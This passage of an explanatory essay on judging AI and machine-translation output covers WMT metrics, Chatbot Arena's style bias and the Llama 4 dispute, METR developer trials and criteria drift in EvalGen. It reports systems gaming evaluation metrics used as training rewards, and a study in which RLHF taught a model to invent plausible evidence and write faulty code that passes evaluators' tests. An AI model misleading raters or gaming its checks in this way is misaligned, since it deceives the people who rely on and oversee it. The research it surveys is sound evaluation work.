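| A | not accept | Fluency: grammar | Minor | −1 |
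| B | bin | Style: register | Minor | −1 |

A scores −6 and B scores −1, which reverses BLEU's ranking. Unlike the payroll reviewer's "evasive", the annotation also gives a colleague a marked word to look at and a category and severity to dispute.

The weights are a value judgement, though. With these weights, a notice with six clumsy phrases scores worse than one whose only fault is a reversed deadline. A payroll company would probably want a much larger penalty for a wrong date, and it has to set that penalty before it compares systems.

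In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) applied MQM to the top systems from the 2020 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in two language pairs. Professional translators annotated the translations with the full document in view. Their ranking differed substantially from WMT's crowd-based ranking, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones.

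Freitag and colleagues also found that some automatic metrics could agree better with the experts' annotations than the crowd workers did. These metrics use embeddings, numerical representations of words in context that a language model has learned, so they can recognize a paraphrase that BLEU would penalize. They outperform the crowd workers only if the experts' annotations are accepted as the standard. The 2018 re-tests support that standard, because they had also found, without using MQM, that professionals notice differences that non-experts miss. Anyone who had chosen metrics by their agreement with the crowd workers could have rejected the better ones.

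Error marking can also miss weaknesses in a translation. In WMT's 2025 competition, literary texts received the highest scores, which surprised the organizers. One possible reason is that they hadn't selected the literary texts for difficulty, as they had most of the others. Another is that a translation can lose the author's voice without containing any errors for an annotator to mark.

### When systems train on the metrics

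Every year, WMT runs a competition for translation systems and a second one that tests metrics against the human ratings from the first. By 2024, WMT was using Error Span Annotation (ESA), a cheaper method related to MQM (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Annotators mark errors as minor or major but don't categorize them, then score the passage from 0 to 100.

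In 2025 the organizers had too many entries to rate by hand, so they first ranked them automatically. For most languages they combined five metrics, two of them LLM judges. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (August 2025) warned that this ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and keep the one a metric scores highest.

The warning was justified. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Its developers had used versions of two of the ranking's metrics as rewards in training. Human annotators usually placed it among the better systems, but rarely first. The two rankings differed most for translation from English into Egyptian Arabic:

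| Translation | Automatic ranking (1 is best) | Human score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 8.6 | 74.0 |
| Professional translator | not ranked | 78.5 |

Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect. Metrics that compare a translation only with its source usually have no information about which dialect the client wanted. An Egyptian reader might well understand the standard Arabic, so a human score of 3 reflects both how useful the text was and how strictly the annotators applied the dialect requirement.

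Lavie and colleagues measured how much such training distorts the metrics. They compared each metric with the human ratings, first on all the translation systems and then without those likely to have trained on metrics. The system-level figures measure how well a metric agrees with people about which of two systems is better and how certain that difference is. The last column covers pairs of translations of the same passage.

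| Metric | All systems | Without metric-trained systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22, trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-src, which sees only the source text | 0.509 | 0.495 | 0.193 |

COMET-22 gains six points when systems that may have trained on similar metrics are excluded. BLEU doesn't change, probably because few developers still optimize for it. Lavie and colleagues advise against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training. OpenAI made this mistake with thumbs-up clicks in April 2025.

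Training on metrics can't be the whole explanation, because removing those systems only brings COMET-22 level with BLEU. The 2025 passages were also longer and harder than in earlier years, and covered more languages. COMET-22 was trained mainly on WMT's direct assessments from 2017 to 2019, the type of rating behind the parity claim, so replacing the human ratings didn't remove the influence of the old ones on the metric.

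The best metric also depends on the decision. GPT-4.1 was best at ranking systems but worse than BLEU on single passages. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from the company Cohere, cites the WMT results as evidence that the trained metrics xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation. Cohere therefore uses an LLM judge that rates adequacy (whether the meaning survives) and fluency separately. That is reasonable for comparing models. For choosing between two translations of a passage to send to a customer, the 2025 results favour the older metrics, although none was good.

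BLEU still has the fault Callison-Burch and colleagues described, and it also depends on the quality of the reference. Its agreement with human rankings was 0.15 lower for language pairs where annotators rated the human reference poorly than for pairs where they ranked it first. Small gains in BLEU are also weak evidence of better translation. Two systems had to differ by 3.0 points on its 100-point scale before there was an 80% chance that human annotators would also find a significant difference. Many researchers had treated a difference of half a point as enough.

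### How far expert annotators agree

Kocmi and colleagues had all the annotators for each language score the same passages, then correlated their scores. The correlation was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, but 0.53 for Estonian, 0.36 for Russian, 0.28 for Japanese, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai. The Japanese and Chinese annotators were professional translators or linguists with experience of evaluating machine translation, so inexperience doesn't explain their low agreement.

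The spread of quality probably explains much of the variation, as it did in Zhu's simulated judge. In Egyptian Arabic, a translation was usually either in the right dialect or almost worthless, and the difference was easy to see. Most of the leading systems for Chinese were good, so annotators disagreed mainly about small faults. In Maasai, nearly everything scored below 10, including the professional translation (9.6). Agreement was so low that it is hard to tell whether that translation was bad or the annotators had unusual standards.

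The system averages can still be useful even when agreement on single passages is low. Each system received about 400 ratings. If a system's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and their errors are independent, its average has a standard error of only 25 / √400 = 1.25 points. Averaging would not remove a preference that all the annotators share.

It is harder to agree on where the errors are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites WMT25 figures for this task, measured by F1, an overlap score that is 100% when two annotators mark exactly the same characters. A second human annotator scored 47%, and the best automatic systems scored 9–13%. A developer can use an LLM judge to rank systems, but should therefore be wary of using the errors it marks to decide what to fix.

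Automatic metrics also miss many disasters, meaning translations that a person scored below 10. Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics detected them. For Egyptian Arabic, a second annotator reached an F1 of 98% and the best metrics reached 84%. The 84% is less impressive than it seems, because so many of the translations were disasters that Sentinel-src, which is not given the translation, reached 76%.

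### Showing annotators several translations at once

Letting annotators compare translations can make expert ratings more consistent. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked and scored English–Japanese translations with one to four versions of the same document on screen. Nine of the ten versions came from machines and one from a person. The annotators also had written descriptions of what each range of scores meant. In a smaller trial with one translation on screen, these descriptions and a clearer interface had reduced the average difference between two annotators' scores from 15.9 points to 13.4.

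| Versions on screen | Seconds per passage | Difference between two annotators | Difference when one annotator repeats | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 points | 9.7 points | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 points | 14.1 points | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 points | 10.5 points | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 points | 8.4 points | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing annotators three versions at once, which cut the time by 31% and produced the highest agreement between annotators. Individual annotators were no more consistent with themselves, however. The researchers expected that an error in one version would help people find errors in the others, but annotators marked fewer errors per passage when they saw several versions. The time per marked error fell by only 13%, so much of the time saved came from marking fewer errors. The errors left unmarked may have been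 trivial or not errors at all, but these measures can't establish that.

The number of versions annotators see at once also affects how human translators compare with machines. When annotators saw one version at a time, the human translation scored 75.5 and came fifth, 4.9 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they saw three, it came third, 1.9 points behind. But in WMT's own 2025 evaluation of the same language pair, which used different annotators and a larger selection of passages, the human translation came first with 89.2 and Gemini second with 85.8.

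The 2018 dispute continues, although machines are now much stronger. In WMT's 2025 competition, the human translation was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, and Gemini matched or beat it in ten. The raters worked with document context and marked errors, so the objections to the Microsoft study mostly don't apply. But the human translations were ordinary professional work, without the extra editing that a published book or a sworn translation gets. And if the result for a language pair reverses when the annotators change, it is too fragile to support a claim of parity for that pair.

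*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) tests another new protocol, RATE, on systems that WMT had already evaluated. In one comparison of eight systems, WMT's annotations separated them into only two significantly different groups, one of which contained seven systems. RATE separated them into seven groups. The researchers got six when they ran ESA themselves, so most of the improvement came from how they carried out the annotation rather than from the new protocol. Separating more groups is also evidence only that the ratings are reliable, and doesn't show whether they are valid.

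WMT (2026) announced changes to its human evaluation. Annotators would compare translations side by side, and WMT would no longer use metrics to drop low-ranked systems before people rated them. In 2025, annotators never saw about 20 systems per language pair, so a system that wrote good Egyptian Arabic but scored badly on the metrics could have gone unnoticed. According to Machine Translate's *WMT26*, the findings paper is subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", and the metrics paper reports that compact open models are competitive evaluators.

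Other changes save money but make the human standard less independent. For its 2026 metrics competition, WMT (2026) specified references that people had made by correcting machine output or that an automatic process had selected, instead of translations written from scratch. A metric that compares wording with such a reference may favour systems similar to the one that produced the reference. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* also cites a study in which people revised a machine's MQM annotations, which revealed missed errors and saved up to 12% of annotation time. If researchers then test that machine against the revised annotations, some of the agreement will come from marks that the annotators left in place. The researchers could measure this by having a second group annotate a sample of the same passages without seeing the machine's marks.

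## When human approval was misled

In 2018, crowd workers rated Microsoft's machine translations as highly as professional ones, but they had missed errors that professional translators noticed. People have made similar mistakes when judging chatbots, which developers train and rank partly by how much people like their answers. Programmers have also misjudged how much time AI saved them.

### Small models that sounded like ChatGPT

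In early 2023 several groups tried to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning (further training) small open models on its answers. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the idea by building their own imitations from GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, Meta's language model.

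About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers were surprised too by how good the answers looked. But when they ran standard tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, training on a broad range of ChatGPT conversations had improved none of the scores and had lowered some. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, ChatGPT scored 31 and the LLaMA models scored as follows:

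| Training | Smaller LLaMA | Larger LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Imitation helped when the training examples resembled the test, but from the broad conversations the models mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One imitation model's comparison of two machine-learning algorithms had ChatGPT's usual overview, list and summary, but was completely wrong. A reader who didn't know the subject would have had little reason to doubt it.

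The crowd workers were partly right, since the imitations did follow instructions much better than the original models. The 70% includes ties, so the workers may still have preferred ChatGPT more often than the imitations. Because the benchmarks used different questions, their scores can't show how many of the approved answers were false. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested the bias more directly with deliberately flawed answers. Raters were more lenient towards factual errors than towards answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

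### Training a model to win approval

The imitations picked up a convincing style by copying it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model would also learn to be convincing if its training rewarded approval. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward typically comes from a second model trained to predict people's ratings.

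In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. The evaluators didn't know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

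| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions; votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs; passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were hardly more accurate after training, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both times, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so they hadn't become careless. The error rate rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in each set-up, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

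Wen and colleagues read the answers and found that the trained model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and no longer contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer. Its faulty programs were harder to read, but they passed the three to five tests that an evaluator typically wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of approval, the model misled people far less often, so the problem was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

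Two features of the design probably made the effect larger. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, but evaluators had only three, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The researchers had also chosen the programming reward to mimic how the evaluators tested code, so the model unsurprisingly learned to pass such tests. The results apply best to reviewers in a hurry, as many people who rate chatbots are.

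The consequences are more serious than those of the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, because a reader who looks for flattery can usually recognize it. A developer who spot-checks a persuasive wrong answer may be fooled just as the original raters were. Both this study and the imitation study used models now several generations old, so their percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Newer evidence on the effect of style comes mainly from Chatbot Arena, the website whose votes supplied one of the rewards.

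### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It began in 2023 as a Berkeley research project, and a company called Arena now runs it.

As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, the ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, the probability that A wins a vote between them is:

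P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The site chooses the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose A beats B in 75% of votes, which puts A's strength about 1.10 above B's, and B beats C in 60%, which puts B's about 0.41 above C's. The model predicts that A would beat C in 82% of votes, even if the two have never been compared directly. The leaderboard shows strengths on a larger scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes.

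To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge 160 pairs of answers and verify the facts with a search engine. Users agreed with these experts 73–83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79–90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the difference to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

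That conclusion is too generous, because each pair included GPT-4-Turbo, which was much stronger than its opponents. Against Llama-2-13b, users chose GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time and one expert chose it 89.4% of the time. If both had voted at random at those rates, they would have agreed on about 75% of the pairs, but they agreed on 72.8%. If every vote is treated as a choice of one model or the other, Cohen's kappa between users and experts ranges from about −0.07 to 0.42 across the four comparisons. A single vote is therefore weak evidence about a single answer. Both groups put GPT-4-Turbo far ahead, so many votes together can still rank models correctly, unless most voters share a bias.

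### Adjusting for length, formatting and tone

In 2024, Claude ranked lower on the leaderboard than people's experience of using it suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, investigated whether style was responsible. It added measures of style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − g × d))

Here d is the difference in style between the two answers, and g is its effect on votes, which the site estimates together with the strengths. For length, d is based on the difference divided by the sum, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. The estimated effect was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A length difference of one unit therefore gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning an otherwise even contest.

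The adjustment changed many models' ranks, both overall and on a subset of hard prompts:

| Model | Overall rank | Adjusted | Rank on hard prompts | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

In this case, informal impressions of Claude were closer to the adjusted ranking than to the original one. But the adjusted ranking isn't necessarily correct. A longer answer may be better because it shows its reasoning, and the formula can't separate the effect of the reasoning on votes from the effect of the length. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomized trials. One way would be to show voters a long and a short version of an answer with the same content.

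In a later analysis, Arena added emojis and tone to the formula. Answers with a very positive tone won 64% of votes against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. A rude answer was right for those users, which is another reason not to treat every effect of style as an error.

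### Llama 4 and the dispute over private testing

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its announcement, which Willison quotes, cited a leaderboard score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That version ranked second. Meta released a different version to the public, which came 32nd when the site tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

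The site published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, in which the model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. In a statement that Willison reposted, the site said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta denied training on test sets and blamed uneven early results on services still adjusting their set-ups. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit".

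Adjusting for style moved the experimental model only from second to fifth, so length and formatting explain little of the gap between it and the other version, which ranked 32nd. The rest of the gap could come from tone and emojis, which the adjustment did not cover, or from a real difference in quality between the two versions. Scores were also close together, so a moderate difference in score could lower a model's rank by many places.

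Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. They analysed 2 million contests and found that a few large companies had tested many versions privately and published only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had also each received about 20% of Arena's data, which could help them train models to suit its voters. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena, which also had an interest in the outcome, disputed much of the analysis.

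| Criticism | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| A few companies could test many versions privately | Any company may, as far as capacity allows; the policy dates from March 2024 |
| Publishing only the best version inflates its score | By about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and less as new votes arrive |
| Training on Arena data raised a win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% | That test used 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, not Arena's voters |
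| Fully open-source models received only 8.9% of the data | Open models account for 40.9% of it |

The last disagreement is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues counted another 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download but whose makers keep other parts private. Adding the 8.9% gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena is probably right that luck adds little. If 27 equally good versions have scores with a standard error of 5 points each, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. A 10-point lead means winning only about 51% of votes, and new votes correct the error.

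But new votes don't correct a bias that voters share, such as a taste for emojis. New clicks didn't correct a shared bias in OpenAI's A/B test of April 2025 either. Arena argued that any larger gain must come from a substantially better model, which assumes that a model that wins more votes is better.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit how many private versions each company could test at once, for example to three. Arena kept publishing results only for publicly available models. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena planned to mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The new votes would help correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because voters shared a taste for emojis.

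### Arena in 2026

Arena has since become a large business. It raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Arena sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and describes itself as a neutral third party, although some of its potential customers are companies whose models it ranks.

Arena has also added an alignment ranking, which covers whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes statements to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task. A voter comparing two polished answers could easily miss these faults, so measuring them separately is an improvement, provided the measurement doesn't also depend on how convincing the answer looks.

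There is also new evidence that voters' standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

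This supports Clifford Adams's guess, made during the complaints about Claude in 2024, that people grow more critical of a model with time. The share also rose among votes from the same internet address, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. The evidence isn't conclusive, because several people can share an address, and the data contain no prompts. Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompts' language, topic and difficulty, but users may still have asked questions that were harder in ways those labels missed.

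A team that tracks the share of answers its users approve of could therefore see that share fall even if the product hasn't changed. Keeping some old models in the test as a reference would help. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to estimate the general trend, the average rise per model shrank from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Comparing two models side by side avoids most of this drift, though it doesn't remove the preference for long or cheerful answers.

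### Programmers who thought AI had saved them time

People can also misjudge their own work with AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial of AI programming tools by METR, which later ran the study of maintainers. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They chose the tasks before METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

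| Source of the figure | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more |

The trial measured speed, not the quality of the output, so it doesn't show that developers misjudge code. The participants' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. They also recorded the times that METR used to measure the slowdown, so their overall impression was inconsistent with their own records.

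The developers couldn't observe how long the same task would have taken without AI. Some found working with AI less tiring, so they may have mistaken an easier task for a quicker one. The developers also spent time prompting the AI, waiting for its answers and checking them, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. METR warned against applying the result to developers who are new to a project, or to later models.

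METR (2026) reported on a second trial in February 2026, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include a small slowdown. The estimate for the original developers had moved from 19% more time to 18% less, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, says it was essentially unchanged.

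METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One developer said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective. It concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

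That conclusion rests partly on conversations with developers, the kind of evidence that was wrong in the first trial. But the selection effects also support it, and models have improved a lot since early 2025, so a speedup is now much more plausible than a slowdown.

A developer can also save time while the team doesn't. *Vibe Coding* cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. The data don't come from a randomized comparison, so AI may not have caused all of this, but they are a reason to measure more than coding time.

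### When expert intuition deserves trust

Psychologists were comparing human judgement with fixed procedures long before chatbots existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' forecasts, such as whether a patient would recover, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas nearly always did at least as well. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 such studies and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6–16%.

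These results don't imply that a team should trust a benchmark over an experienced reader, because researchers had tested the formulas against actual outcomes, whereas few teams have tested their benchmark against anything their customers experience. Meehl also recognized that a person may know something the formula leaves out. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. A reviewer who notices a fault the rubric doesn't cover is in a similar position. But people tend to see too many exceptions, which is one reason the formulas did so well.

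In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman, a co-author of *Noise*, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters make decisions, agreed that intuition can be trusted only when two conditions are met. The environment must be regular enough that the signs a person notices predict the outcome, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters often meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters usually don't. Feeling confident is not good evidence that either condition holds.

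The crowd workers in the imitation study probably took well-organized, technical writing as a sign that the writer knew the subject. That is often true of people, but fine-tuning let a small model produce the style without the knowledge. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training made such signs even less reliable because it rewarded whatever led people to approve. Practice on the earlier model's obvious contradictions would have prepared people poorly for the later model's consistent but false arguments.

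Arena's voters get immediate feedback about which models wrote the answers, but not about which answer was correct. Someone who votes a thousand times could become good at recognizing Claude without getting better at noticing false claims.

METR's developers had met both conditions for judging code in their own projects, where failing tests and colleagues' objections reveal mistakes within days. They had not met the second condition for judging how much time AI saved, because nobody does the same task twice under the same circumstances. A person's skill at one kind of judgement is therefore weak evidence of their skill at another.

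The payroll reviewer's intuition should be judged in the same way. After six years on the support desk, she has probably learned which answers confuse customers, because confused customers tend to write back within the hour. She may be much worse at noticing a wrong tax rule if such errors surface only at the end of the year. Her team could give her the feedback she lacks by mixing answers with known errors into her reading and telling her afterwards which ones she missed. It should repeat this with each new model, because if a model writes differently, its errors may also be hard to notice for different reasons.

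## How grading outputs changes the criteria

The payroll reviewer could turn "evasive" into a written criterion, but reading more outputs leads people to keep revising such criteria. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that builds automatic checks to match a person's own grades.

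### How EvalGen chooses its checks

EvalGen starts from a prompt that a developer has written and a batch of outputs that a model has produced from it.

1. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reads the prompt and proposes criteria in plain language, such as a limit on length. The developer edits the list and decides whether code or an LLM judge should test each criterion.
2. GPT-4 writes candidate checks for each criterion, usually several. A check is either a short Python program or a set of instructions for a judge, and it passes or fails an output. EvalGen runs every candidate on all the outputs.
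3. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad. EvalGen alternates between outputs that its checks suggest are bad and outputs that look fine, so that the sample is likely to contain both.
4. When the developer stops, EvalGen keeps the candidate for each criterion that best matches the grades, and shows how well the whole set of checks matches them.

A developer who prefers to can grade a few outputs before seeing any criteria.

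An output fails the set if it fails any one check. Shankar and colleagues measure the match between checks and grades as follows:

coverage = bad outputs that fail the set / all bad outputs

false failure rate (FFR) = good outputs that fail the set / all good outputs

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + (1 − FFR))

Alignment is the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of good outputs that pass. It is low when either is low, so a check that passes everything or fails everything scores zero.

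Suppose the payroll reviewer marks 20 answers, 8 as bad and 12 as good. One check fails answers that don't name a menu, and another fails answers longer than 120 words.

| Checks | Bad answers failed | Good answers failed | Coverage | FFR | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | 5 of 8 | 1 of 12 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Length | 3 of 8 | 3 of 12 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 7 of 8 | 4 of 12 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

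Adding the length check hardly changes the alignment, although the team now catches two more bad answers and wrongly fails three more good ones. That is acceptable if failing an answer only means that a colleague reviews it, but not if the customer gets no answer. EvalGen therefore lets the developer set a maximum false failure rate.

A single grade of good or bad also doesn't show which criterion an output failed. If only two of the eight bad answers omit the menu, a perfect menu check has a coverage of 0.25, and a sloppy one that also fails some rude answers will score higher. Grading each criterion separately would solve this, and four of the nine practitioners who tried EvalGen asked for it even though it takes longer.

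Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without asking anyone. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Each set wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On 84 summaries of medical conversations, both tools caught only a third of the bad outputs. The researchers had graded all the outputs and supplied EvalGen's criteria, which probably helped it. Even so, the checks were only a starting point, because they made too many mistakes to replace reading the outputs.

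### What drift looked like

The nine practitioners had all built products on language models. They had up to 40 minutes to produce checks for a prompt that extracts up to three well-known people or other entities from a tweet and describes each in a sentence. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had.

Two participants, for example, began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided to accept those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Others disagreed about a rule against hashtags. One participant thought that "#Nike" in a tweet should not produce the entity "Nike" at all, while another objected only to the "#" symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol, so it matched only the second person's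 grades. The first had worked out what the rule should mean only after grading several outputs. A third participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Some participants also went back and changed earlier grades. One twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with previous grades, even though they did not believe it was bad.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs, which fits what the participants did. They also doubt that more time would have settled the criteria. That is more speculative, because a 40-minute session would look much the same whether criteria settle after two hours or never.

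Criteria drift covers different kinds of change, and a team should not treat them all the same way. The participant with the hashtag rule worked out what they had meant by it, and those who added criteria had noticed faults they hadn't foreseen. The two who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realized that it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to one the model could meet.

### Later studies of the same process

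Other researchers have since observed people revising criteria. Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked eight practitioners to choose the best model for writing headlines. One struggled because the tool required criteria before showing any headlines. Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, in *MetricMate*, had six people write criteria for a hospital chatbot while reading 50 of its exchanges with patients. They found it much easier to pick out bad replies than to explain what was wrong with them.

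Revising the criterion is one way to bring a person and an LLM judge into agreement, but there are others. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) studied 15 practitioners who carried out 131 evaluations with LLM judges. Some made their criteria more specific, some changed their own verdicts, and some switched to another judge model. Changing a verdict is right if the judge pointed out a real error, but it is also the easiest way to reach agreement. *EvalAssist* also warns against criteria that are too specific to one task, and suggests showing people a wider range of tasks.

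*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of how reading outputs changes criteria. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users and five language models wrote criteria for three prompts in one or both fields. For each prompt, they wrote a first set from the prompt alone, then added or revised criteria after reading three answers. The table shows the average number of criteria per dietitian on some of the topics.

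| Topic | Before reading answers | After reading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable wording | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |
| Diet safety | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Personalization | 2.2 | 1.0 |

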